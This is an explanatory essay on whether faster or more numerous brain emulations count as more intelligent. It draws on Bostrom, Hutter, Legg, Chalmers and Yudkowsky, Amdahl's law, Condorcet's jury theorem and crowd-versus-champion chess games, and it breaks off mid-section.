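# Does simulating more brains at once, or one brain faster, make a system more intelligent?

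## What "faster", "more" and "more intelligent" mean

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain, but philosophers and computer scientists have argued about them for decades, partly because an emulation, unlike a living brain, would run faster on a faster computer and could be copied onto other computers.

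Suppose a laboratory runs one brain emulation at ordinary human speed, and the laboratory's computing power then doubles. It could use the extra power to run the emulation twice as fast, or to run a second copy alongside the first. Either way, the amount of thinking done per hour doubles. Has anything in the laboratory become more intelligent, or does the laboratory only get more work done?

The answer matters a great deal if thinking is the main limit on human progress. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the main thing that limits how fast civilization develops. People have long faced the choice between more time and more minds, such as when deciding whether to extend a deadline or hire more people.

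### The argument that more computing means more intelligence

The case for "more intelligent" has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More computation allows more thought.
2. More thought gives better decisions.
3. Being more intelligent means making better decisions across many kinds of task.
4. So more computation makes a system more intelligent.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) considers a mind that can take twice as many sequential steps as a human brain in the same time. For every second that passes outside, such a mind might experience two seconds and have twice as many thoughts. Even a mind that is only 10% faster gains more than a month over a year.

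However, premise 1 is about thoughts per hour, while premise 2 is about thought per decision. An emulation that runs at double speed and makes each decision in half the time does the same amount of thinking about each one as before. The two premises connect only if the number of decisions stays fixed and the extra thought goes into those decisions.

Even then, premise 2 holds only under certain conditions. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) reasons that a mind that speeds up relative to its surroundings can think more about what it observes, and that this "should lead to better decisions". But he suspects that a fixed stock of information can support only so much thinking, and he adds that extra computation helps only if the decision procedure uses it well. Anytime algorithms do use it well, because they can be stopped at any point and return their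 best answer so far, which improves the longer they run. Hutter notes, though, that on realistic learning problems many algorithms level off short of the best possible answer and do not improve with more running time.

He is even more skeptical about adding minds. He sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. He offers no data for this, so his claim challenges premise 2 more than it refutes it.

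### Speed, numbers and quality

"More thought" can mean more serial speed or more parallel capacity. *Serial speed* is how many steps of thought, each depending on the one before, a system completes in an hour of real time. Running a brain twice as fast doubles it. *Parallel capacity* is how many lines of thought the system can run at once, which doubles when a second copy of the brain is added.

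Whether a faster brain or more brains would help depends on the task, particularly its *serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A proof in which every lemma rests on the previous lemma has great serial depth, so a second mathematician can do little to speed it up. Checking ten thousand ledger entries for typing errors has almost no serial depth, so a second clerk halves the time.

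When most people call one person cleverer than another, they have in mind *quality*, meaning what a mind can grasp or solve at all. "Faster" and "more" describe only how quickly or how often it does so.

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, sorts minds far beyond the human level into three forms along much the same lines. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints his example of an emulation that is sped up a million times and does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as the EA Forum's glossary entry *Quality superintelligence* puts it. That phrase is nearly circular, but Bostrom explains it by analogy.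 According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, he compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it.

The EA Forum's definition of the collective form requires the many intellects together to far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A million copies of an emulation that worked no better together than ten would therefore not qualify, however much hardware they used, and the definition doesn't imply that adding copies will ever make a group qualify.

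Bostrom also separates what each form can do directly from what it can do eventually. The three forms suit different tasks, so their "direct reach" differs, but each could in time build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. This is true, but it makes it too easy to answer "yes" to the laboratory's question. If the double-speed emulation spends its extra years designing a better mind, that mind is more intelligent, but the emulation itself may be just as clever as it was at the start.

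### What counts as more intelligent

Premise 3 relies on a definition of intelligence from *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program.

They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent π and an environment μ take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and so on. Write V for the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

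$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count the most. Nobody can work out the sum, because no general procedure can find K. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a test. The definition still ranks some cases clearly. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it plays one game superbly but fails at everything else, including environments far simpler than chess.

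This formula doesn't count how long an agent takes to compute its moves, so an emulation that makes the same moves in half the time gets the same score. Legg and Hutter intended this. They considered definitions that include efficiency, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. They judged the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems at a human level, nobody would rate it as more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. The only kind of speed that raises a score on their measure is learning from fewer observations.

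Speed can still matter under this definition. Suppose that each turn lasts a tenth of a second, and that an agent still thinking when the turn ends makes a blank move. A faster emulation can then make moves that a slower one misses, which can raise its score. Its score can also rise if the environment waits for each move and the emulation uses its extra computation to find a better one. So on this definition, extra computation can raise the score only if it changes what the agent does.

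Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by outward behaviour. They would count even an absurdly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. By that standard, two copies and a rule that merges their answers into one action make up a single agent. The rule is called *aggregation*, and it may be a vote, an average, or a check that picks out the right answer. A bad rule can make the agent perform poorly even when both copies are good, so a test of the agent's intelligence also tests the rule.

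*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, behind the 2<sup>−K</sup> weights. This dispute matters for the laboratory's question because the size of an improvement across many tasks depends on how much each task counts. If extra thinking helps mainly in complicated situations, a measure that gives most of its weight to simple ones will show almost no gain, while a different weighting might show a large one.

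Some of the disagreement is only about words. Sotala distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power", a mind's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. A person who gains a loyal twin has more optimization power but isn't necessarily more intelligent.

Three yardsticks keep these senses apart:

- output per hour of real time;
- output per unit of *subjective time*, which is time as counted in the simulated mind's own steps of thought;
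- the hardest problem that the system can solve with unlimited time.

The first two follow Hutter, who measures a mind's performance against both an outside clock and the mind's own. The third comes closest to quality.

Suppose an emulated translator translates ten pages in a working day and cannot read Linear A, the undeciphered script of Bronze Age Crete. At double speed, it translates twenty pages per day of real time but still ten per subjective day. Two copies at the original speed also translate twenty pages per real day, ten each. Neither change enables the system to read Linear A. A thousand subjective years of study might be enough to decipher it, as might a thousand colleagues, but the doubled output is not evidence for or against either possibility.

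By the third yardstick, doubling an emulation's speed can never help, because the slow emulation solves the same problems in two years that the fast one solves in one. But real problems have deadlines. If a patient needs a diagnosis by evening, a mind that would reach it by midnight fails. Under a deadline, serial speed can determine whether a problem gets solved at all, and from outside this looks exactly like a difference in quality.

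The third yardstick also has a weakness, because "unlimited time", read literally, allows brute force. An unintelligent but patient person with endless paper could play perfect chess by following every line to the end of the game, which no real computer can do. Legg and Hutter similarly remark that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually succeed without much intelligence. The yardstick is useful only if taken more loosely to mean the point past which more hours of thinking in its own way would not help this mind.

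### What a second worker is worth

Some of what doubling can and cannot do is plain arithmetic. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl supplied the best-known piece of it in 1967, for machines with several processors. Let f be the share of a job that workers can divide among them, and n the number of workers. If the whole job takes one worker a day, then the indivisible part still takes 1−f of a day and the rest takes f/n of a day, so the speed-up is

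$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

With f = 0.9, two workers finish 1.82 times as fast as one, and ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast. No number of workers can finish more than 10 times as fast, because adding workers doesn't shorten the remaining tenth of the job.

The same formula applies to a single fast thinker who has to wait for the outside world. Here f is the share of time spent thinking, and n is the factor by which the thinking speeds up. A ten-day project might consist of nine days of thought and one day of waiting for a laboratory result. At double speed it takes five and a half days. At a million times human speed the thought takes less than a second, but the project still takes a day. Bostrom gives the example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for hours. It has time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap,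 but it cannot make the cup land sooner.

The letter f stands for different quantities in the two cases. Suppose two minds could share only six of the nine days of thought, because the other three are steps that must be done in order. Two copies would then finish the project in seven days, and one emulation at double speed would finish it in five and a half. The project would take four days with unlimited copies and one day with unlimited speed. *Superintelligence 5* concludes more generally that a single mind of comparable speed should do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do, since the group has to split the task and spend effort on communication. The guide allows one exception, for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, but partly withdraws it because one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

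Amdahl's formula gives pessimistic results because it assumes that the size of the job is fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson answered in 1988, as Sotala recounts, that in practice the divisible part of a problem grows as people feed in more data, while the serial part stays the same size. In the ten-day project, two copies that use the full ten days instead of stopping early complete sixteen days' worth of work, made up of the four days that can't be divided and twelve days of shared work done in the remaining six. The result comes no sooner, but it is broader or more detailed. Both calculations ignore the losses that come from dividing work. Real groups lose part of their potential to coordination, waiting and reduced effort, which psychologists call *process loss*, and past some point adding another worker can make the job take longer.

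All of this concerns jobs that somebody can certainly finish. For a problem that may defeat everyone, a different sum applies. If each try succeeds with chance p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 0.19 in two tries and 0.65 in ten. This formula is the most favourable to adding tries, and it seems to turn quantity into quality, because for any p above zero the chance approaches certainty as the number of tries grows.

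It only works, though, if somebody can recognise the right answer when it appears. This is easy with a combination lock, because the lock either opens or doesn't. But if ten people propose ten explanations of a historical event and nobody can tell which is right, picking one at random brings the chance of being right back down to 0.1.

A success rate can also mislead here. Suppose a mind tries a hundred problems once each and solves ten. If it has a one in ten chance of solving each problem on any try, ten tries at each will solve about 65 of them. But if ten of the problems are easy for it and it can't solve the other ninety, it will still solve only ten, even with ten thousand tries at each. The success rate after one try is the same in both cases, so only more tries can show which case holds.

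Where nobody can recognise the right answer, a group can vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often the majority is right when a question has two possible answers and people vote independently. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. If each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority vote among three people is right with probability 0.648, and among 101 people with probability about 0.98. If each has a 0.4 chance, the probability is 0.352 for three people and close to zero for 101.

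The laboratory has two voters. When they agree, their shared answer stands, and when they disagree, they toss a coin. The pair is therefore right with chance p, the same as one voter alone, so the second copy doesn't improve accuracy on a yes-or-no question that nobody can check.

For numerical estimates, such as the weight of an ox or next year's rainfall, a group can take the average, and here even a second opinion helps, as long as the two do not err together. Let s² be the variance of one estimate, which is the average squared distance of its scatter around its own mean, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two estimators. The variance of the average of n estimates is

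$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0, and a second estimator halves the variance. If r is 0.5, a second estimator removes only a quarter of it. As the group grows, the term (1−r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so *correlated errors*, the mistakes that several minds tend to make together, limit how far adding people can reduce the variance. At r = 0.5, the average of an infinite group has the same variance as the average of two independent people. The formula does not include a bias that everyone shares, such as a habit of guessing ten per cent too high, because a shared bias shifts the average without adding to the scatter.

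Two copies of one emulated mind that start from the same state, see the same evidence and involve no randomness will give the same estimate, with the same error. The correlation between their errors, r, is then 1, and averaging their answers gives the same answer as either copy alone.

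## A simulated brain run at double speed, and two copies run side by side

Nobody can run the laboratory's experiment yet, so for a human brain both doublings remain thought experiments. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the largest brain map as of September 2026 is that of a male fruit fly. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the fly's count at just over 166,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the part that joins the two.

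The experiments depend on what "emulation" means. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Both produce the same outputs as the original, but only an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Because it works through the same internal causes, an emulation at double speed should do whatever the original person would do with twice as much time, and it should get bored if that person would.

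### A faster mind in a slow world

Hutter imagines a computer that simulates a whole world, including its inhabitants. If the computer gets faster, everything in that world speeds up equally, so the inhabitants cannot tell. Their thoughts keep pace with events, and their conversations and card games go just as they would have at the original speed. If they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down, and the people outside seem slower to them but no less clever.

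A speedup makes a difference only if the mind and its surroundings speed up by different amounts. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues who then speed up. You would get more done, at least until their replies arrived faster than you could read them. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but has fewer new observations to think about.

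Hutter compares the results by three clocks. He treats faster surroundings and a slower mind as the same thing:

| Clock | Only the mind speeds up | Only the surroundings speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | More thought behind decisions | More information behind decisions |
| The mind's subjective time | Better reasoned but less informed decisions | Better informed but less reasoned decisions |
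| The surroundings' own time | More intelligent decisions | Less intelligent decisions |

Hutter makes these judgements without measurements. Suppose, for example, that an emulated doctor watches a patient's monitor, which gives one reading a minute. At ordinary speed the doctor has 60 seconds to think about each reading, and at double speed it has 120 subjective seconds. At double speed it sees 30 readings per subjective hour instead of 60, so it is less informed by its own clock. But at any given time on the ward clock, it has seen as many readings as the slower doctor and has thought about each one for twice as long. The patient is no worse off, and benefits if the extra minute of thought leads to better treatment.

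At the speed of Bostrom's emulation, 10,000 times human speed, a doctor would have almost seven subjective days between one heart rate reading and the next, which is more time than anyone needs to think about a single reading. Hutter, though, finds this limit on useful thinking "much less clear" than the opposite limit, on how much information a slow mind can use. The fast doctor would run out of new facts about this patient long before running out of things to learn, because it could also spend the week reading medical textbooks, which hold far more information than the monitor provides.

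Extra thinking also helps only where performance can still improve. People can easily learn the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses, and a player who knows it gets no better by thinking faster. Perfect play is out of reach in chess, so there is always room to improve. Hutter points out that if people were already close to the best possible performance at real-world goals, more advanced minds could differ from them only in speed and in the information they have. He doubts that people are that close but can't rule it out.

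A brain has no setting for how long to think, unlike some chess programs. An emulated proofreader who reads each page once will still read each page only once when run at double speed, unless somebody asks for a second reading.

### The speed explosion

A mind that designs computers can use extra speed to gain still more speed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years that their designers work, and that the designers are artificial minds running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one real year, and the two years after that take six months. The total number of real years is

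$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Speed would therefore grow without limit within four years if the laws of physics allowed it. Chalmers says they do not, but he sees no reason to think human brains are near the physical limits.

He treats the speed explosion as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He then combines the two. If every machine can design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent in two subjective years, both speed and intelligence grow without limit within four objective years.

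Greater speed makes the gains in intelligence arrive sooner, but the gains all come from the better designs. After ten generations, just under four years have passed, and the machines are 1,024 times as fast and, if the 10% gain compounds, about 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the increases in speed, they would take twenty years to reach the same level of intelligence. If they got faster without the 10% gain, they would end up 1,024 times as fast but no more intelligent than at the start. Chalmers assumes from the outset that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence.

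The premise about computers has not held up well. Chalmers had quoted a 1996 version of the argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky abandoned the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He noted that the serial speed of processors had stopped doubling in about 2004, and he expected more from better algorithms than from faster hardware.

If the laboratory's computing power doubles today, it will probably have twice as many processors rather than faster ones. It can still speed up an emulation by giving each processor fewer neurons to simulate, because the neurons in a brain work at the same time. But the processors must then exchange signals twice as often, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that for mammal-sized brains the main hardware bottlenecks are memory and the connections between processors, not raw processing power. Two separate copies don't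 need to exchange signals with each other, so the same money would buy a second copy more easily than double speed.

### Chains of thought that numbers cannot shorten

Double speed may still be worth the extra cost. Yudkowsky describes time as the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. A chain of discoveries that must happen in order like this has great serial depth.

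Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience: a human neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does within a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. The visual cortex can perform billions of operations in that second because billions of neurons work at once, but it cannot perform a billion operations that each depend on the one before.

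Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary computer processor from 2013 gets through about 10<sup>14</sup> events in sequence in a day. At a hundred steps a second, a sequence would reach only 8.6 million steps in a day, so the processor's is more than ten million times as long. He also calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks, a hundredth of the number of events the processor gets through in a day.

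This comparison exaggerates how fast an emulation would be. One processor event may be a single multiplication, and an emulation needs many of those for each step of its thinking. Suppose that simulating a millisecond of brain activity takes a thousand events in sequence, including the wait for signals from other processors. At 10<sup>14</sup> events a day, the processor performs about a billion a second, enough to simulate a million milliseconds of brain activity. The emulation would then run about a thousand times as fast as a brain, rather than ten million times.

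Yudkowsky thinks that physics would allow a speed-up of at least a million times. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as the theoretical minimum. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human would experience a year in 31 seconds.

### Waiting for the telescope

Thinking faster helps little when research has to wait for an instrument. Yudkowsky argues both sides of this objection. High-energy physics depends on particle accelerators and much of astronomy on space telescopes, which are expensive and slow to build. If all astronomers thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, he expects they would just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". In theoretical mathematics, by contrast, computers rarely helped when he wrote, and progress depended on how fast mathematicians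 could think.

Yudkowsky concludes that instruments are not the bottleneck in most areas of research, because most laboratories close overnight. Nobody would switch off a particle accelerator so that the physicists could sleep, because every minute of its time is booked. If a laboratory does close, its work must be limited by its researchers' time rather than by access to its instruments.

This is good evidence for the value of doubling a researcher's speed, but much weaker evidence for that of a millionfold speed-up. A laboratory that uses its instruments eight hours a day could serve researchers who worked three times as fast, because the instruments are idle for the other sixteen. Beyond that speed, the researchers would have to wait or buy more instruments. Some experiments also run overnight with nobody there, and a cell culture that needs twelve hours to grow will need twelve hours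 however fast the biologist thinks.

Yudkowsky replies that people would then invest in faster instruments. They have had little reason to do so until now, because nobody can speed up a human brain and slow brains would have remained the bottleneck. He concedes that building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting a program. In the meantime, he suggests, a fast mind could get more out of existing data and look for problems whose solution would lead quickly to better tools. His example is predicting the shapes of proteins, which he thought might soon lead to machines built out of molecules.

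AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins, but machines of that kind have not followed. AlphaFold also learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so predicting those shapes took more than thought alone. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, though, because he was describing a far more capable mind. He pictures that mind as a whole civilization trapped in a box with a slow internet connection, using every means available to get faster tools, rather than as a fast spirit trapped inside a statue.

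### What a fast mind still might not understand

Yudkowsky still does not expect faster hardware to be the main driver of an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't think human minds can understand everything if they run for long enough. He discusses Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which any mind that has reached the human level can think about anything thinkable. Many human-level minds in the novel run on fast computers, but there are no superintelligences because there is no higher level of intelligence to reach.

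Yudkowsky finds this implausible. He writes that some people probably can't understand linear algebra at all. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

Running the person faster helps little here, as a rough calculation shows. Yudkowsky assumes the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, each active about once a second. If the person works out one synapse's activity per second, simulating one second of von Neumann's thinking takes about three million years. Running the person a million times as fast reduces this to three years. By Legg and Hutter's standard, which is based only on behaviour, the person and the tape together are as intelligent as von Neumann if time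 doesn't matter, but they would be too slow to meet any practical deadline.

Hutter also compares humans with dogs. Humans are more intelligent but not faster, and a dog's mind run at very high speed, which the writer Vernor Vinge once imagined, would presumably still be a dog's mind. This doesn't settle what would happen to a human mind at high speed, because people can invent notation, write things down and spend years learning to think in new ways. A student who fails to understand linear algebra in one year may understand it after three, in which case the obstacle was time. Yudkowsky claims that for some people and some subjects the obstacle is the brain itself. He offers no evidence about when more time would help and when it wouldn't, and nobody can test this on an emulation.

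### Two copies that think the same thoughts

Solomonoff also considered what Chalmers calls a "population explosion", in which the number of artificial researchers grows instead of their speed. The smallest version of this for the laboratory is running a second copy of the simulated brain.

An identical copy with the same inputs may add nothing by itself. Suppose a book is misplaced in a library with a hundred shelves, and the laboratory gives each emulation its own simulated version of the library to search. Both start at the same shelf, walk in the same direction and find the book at the same moment, so the search takes as long as it would with one emulation.

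The laboratory can fix this by telling one copy to start from the far end, which cuts the longest possible search from a hundred shelves to fifty. Random noise in the simulation would also make the two copies diverge, but less usefully, because they might still search many of the same shelves. How much a second copy adds therefore depends on how well somebody has divided the work.

A second, identical emulation could reveal a hardware fault in the first, but not a mistake in reasoning that both of them make. Similarly, four computers on the Space Shuttle ran the same flight software and compared their results, so that if one broke down the other three could override it. An error in the software would have affected all four, so the Shuttle also carried a fifth computer with software that a separate team had written.

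In a 2006 paper called *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom considers whether two brains in exactly the same state have one experience between them or two. He argues that they have two, so a second brain in the same pain doubles the amount of pain. He also thinks the number can be a fraction, such as when a computer contains a partial duplicate of its own circuits. His answer could matter a great deal for how people should treat emulations, but it has no bearing on their ability. Two identical emulations find the missing book no sooner than one, even if the search contains twice as much experience. They can find it sooner if they start from opposite ends, whether or not they experience anything.

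### What copies can do that colleagues cannot

Once copies have different tasks, they are much like human colleagues. Their most obvious advantage is that the laboratory has to train only one of them. If training a surgeon takes twelve years, ten human surgeons need 120 years of training in total, while ten emulated surgeons need twelve. Sotala lists copying among the advantages of digital minds. It is also central to the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of emulations, in which he expects workers to create short-lived copies of themselves for tasks that take a few hours.

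Copying could increase output enormously without making anyone more intelligent. Yudkowsky describes an earlier model of Hanson's in which computers can do skilled human work and the world economy doubles within months. Yudkowsky points out that the model doesn't include anyone smarter than the smartest existing human. Hutter makes a similar point about a virtual world that uses all its extra computing power to add inhabitants. The society may produce more inventions per year, but each inhabitant has only as much computation as before, so each one's intelligence stays bounded. He allows that the whole society might be more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no guarantee that this continues as the society grows.

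Copies might also cooperate better than people do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group should lose less to slacking and infighting than a human team does. But copies don't automatically have the same interests. If a selfish man wants to own a particular house, each of his copies will want it for himself.

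Merging is the advantage that would make the most difference. Two copies would work apart for a day and then combine what they had learned into one mind. Sotala has written about joining minds directly, and Yudkowsky imagines a mind that analyses a problem, sends its complete state of mind to a hundred others who each explore a variation, and then combines their discoveries. A pair that could merge easily would be much closer to one mind at double speed.

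Nobody knows whether two copies could be merged after they have learned different things. An emulation can be copied like a file, without understanding how it works, but merging two of them requires knowing which changes in each brain hold the new knowledge and how to combine them without damaging the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scientists still can't work out what a brain circuit does from its structure alone, which is a much more basic problem.

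Copies that don't merge have to talk to each other. Two copies form one pair, but ten form 45, so the work of keeping everyone informed can grow faster than the number of copies. Yudkowsky adds that speech is an inefficient way to share ideas, because the listener has to rebuild what the speaker has already worked out.

It isn't obvious how much a group would gain from sharing its thinking better. Yudkowsky considers a scenario in which progress depends on how much thinking people can pass on for others to build on. In that scenario, a hundred million people who pass on 1% of their thinking contribute as much as a million who pass on all of it, and far more than a thousand copies who share everything. But he also notes that the printing press seems to have had larger effects than writing itself, even though it only made it easier to share knowledge that people could already write down. The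 scenario also compares groups of very different sizes. By the same arithmetic, a thousand copies who share everything would contribute a hundred times as much as a thousand people who share 1%.

Perfect sharing would not remove the errors that copies have in common. If the emulated surgeon overlooks a certain kind of tumour on scans, all ten copies overlook it, and a second opinion from any of them is worth very little. Ten human surgeons with different teachers would be slower and more expensive to train, but one of them might notice the tumour. As the copies gain different experience, their errors should become less alike, but the copies also become harder to coordinate because each knows less about what the others know.

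### A proof and a reading list

Suppose the laboratory gives its emulation two jobs that each take ten hours at ordinary speed. One is a proof with ten one-hour steps, each of which depends on the previous one. The other is a reading list of ten papers that take an hour each.

At double speed, the emulation finishes the proof in five hours instead of ten. Adding a second copy doesn't shorten the ten hours, because each step depends on the one before it. The second copy could check each step while the first works on the next. This might catch careless slips, but probably not a false belief about mathematics that both copies hold. If the proof requires an idea that the emulation would never have, neither running it faster nor adding a copy helps.

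If the job is to find which paper on the reading list mentions a particular chemical, doubling the speed and adding a second copy work equally well. One emulation at double speed reads the ten papers in five hours, and two copies reading five papers each take the same time.

Now suppose the job is to notice how the papers fit together. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and the fast reader can compare all of them. Each copy has read only five papers, which form ten pairs, so between them the copies can compare 20. In the other 25 pairs, each copy has read only one of the two papers, so the copies have to talk to compare those pairs. If they take turns summarising their papers, at twelve minutes per paper, they need two more hours. They finish in seven hours instead of five, and each knows half of the papers only from a summary.

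Both changes lose most of their value if the papers arrive slowly. Suppose a library sends the first paper at once and then one more each hour, so that the last arrives after nine hours. A single emulation at ordinary speed finishes after ten hours, and so do two copies. A single emulation at double speed finishes after nine and a half hours and spends four and a half of them waiting for papers.

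## One chess champion against thousands of players

Nobody can copy a chess champion, but several websites have had one play against thousands of people, who vote on each of their side's moves. These games are useful for studying what happens when more minds work on a problem, because chess has a definite result and computers can judge each move afterwards.

The best-known opponents are Garry Kasparov in 1999, Viswanathan Anand in 2024 and Magnus Carlsen in 2025, all of whom have held the world title. Chess.com hosted the games against Anand and Carlsen, and has since hosted others against Levy Rozman, a popular chess broadcaster, and Judit Polgar, the strongest woman in chess history.

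| Year | Opponent | Players in the crowd | Official advisers | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kasparov | over 50,000 | 4 | lost after 62 moves |
| 2024 | Anand | 68,969 | 4 | lost after 24 moves |
| 2025 | Carlsen | over 143,000 | 5 | drew after 32 or 33 moves |
| 2025 | Rozman | 225,054 | 2 | lost after 41 moves |
| 2026 | Polgar | over 77,000 | 1 | lost after 27 moves |

### How the crowd of 1999 chose its moves

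Microsoft hosted the game against Kasparov. According to Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World*, more than 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Anyone could vote for any move, and the crowd played whichever got the most votes, even if that was well under half. Kasparov had 12 hours to choose his move. The advisers then had 12 hours to write recommendations, the crowd had 18 hours to discuss them and vote, and Microsoft took six hours to check the votes. One move by each side therefore took two days, and the game took four months.

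An earlier online crowd had lost easily to another champion, Anatoly Karpov, so Microsoft gave this crowd more help. It set up a discussion forum and appointed four advisers aged 14 to 19. Kasparov had apparently suggested using junior players (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*).

Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, was 15 and the US women's champion. Most of the experts ignored the forum, but she read it, collected the best ideas and published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the replies to them and why some fail. Volunteers could see which lines others had already refuted and work on something else. For move 10, she found a move that nobody had played in any recorded game. She persuaded a second adviser to recommend it too, and it won 53% of the vote.

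From then until move 50, the crowd played Krush's recommendation every time. On move 18, her choice won by 43% to 35% over the move that all three other advisers preferred. Krush, a teenager, was already drawing on other people's work before anyone voted on her recommendations. The idea for move 18 came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who had started writing to her.

The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) attributes the defeat to voters who ignored the best advice at a key moment. That moment was probably move 51, when the crowd rejected Krush's choice for the first time, by 39% to 34%. But later computer analysis, which solved that ending completely, shows that the crowd could still have drawn. It lost the draw on move 54, when voters followed Krush, their usual leader, and the forum in choosing a pawn move. Another adviser had suggested a queen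 move that would have held the draw, as The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024) confirms.

### Anand and Carlsen

Anand's game was much shorter. Green, in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, reports that the crowd again played the first new move of the opening, and a good one. But Anand had studied Kasparov's experience and chose a murky opening in which the crowd could easily go wrong. On move 14 the crowd captured a pawn with its queen, an obviously attractive move because it also defended one of the crowd's pawns and attacked one of Anand's. The Spectator calls the capture superficial, because Anand answered with a queen move that began a crushing attack. Two quieter-looking alternatives would have been stronger.

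Carlsen played Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Each side had 24 hours per move. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd cast 508,000 votes and wrote more than 30,000 forum comments in six weeks. That is about 16,000 votes per move, so on average only about one player in nine voted on each move. The game ended in a draw when the same position came up for the third time. TarjeiJS and Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* both count 32 moves, while The Week in Chess counts 33. The counts may differ only in whether they include the last repeated move.

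Carlsen said the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", though "maybe not going for the most enterprising options". He thought his position was slightly better early on, but after that he got no chances.

The crowd nearly blundered on move five, when 35% voted for a bishop move that would have lost a piece. The move it played won by only 700 votes. On move 12 it played a pawn move that Carlsen was glad to see at first, but he then realised it was good. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, said the team had felt "demoralized" by the same move. The crowd seems to have found one of its best moves without knowing how good it was.

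### What voting can and cannot do

Thousands of weak voters don't ruin a game, which is surprising at first. One voter, commenting under Nielsen's essay, recalled expecting Kasparov to win easily, because he thought a crowd picking more or less at random between the advisers' suggestions could play no better than the advisers. Another commenter, a strong player called Steven, pointed out that bad votes are spread across different moves.

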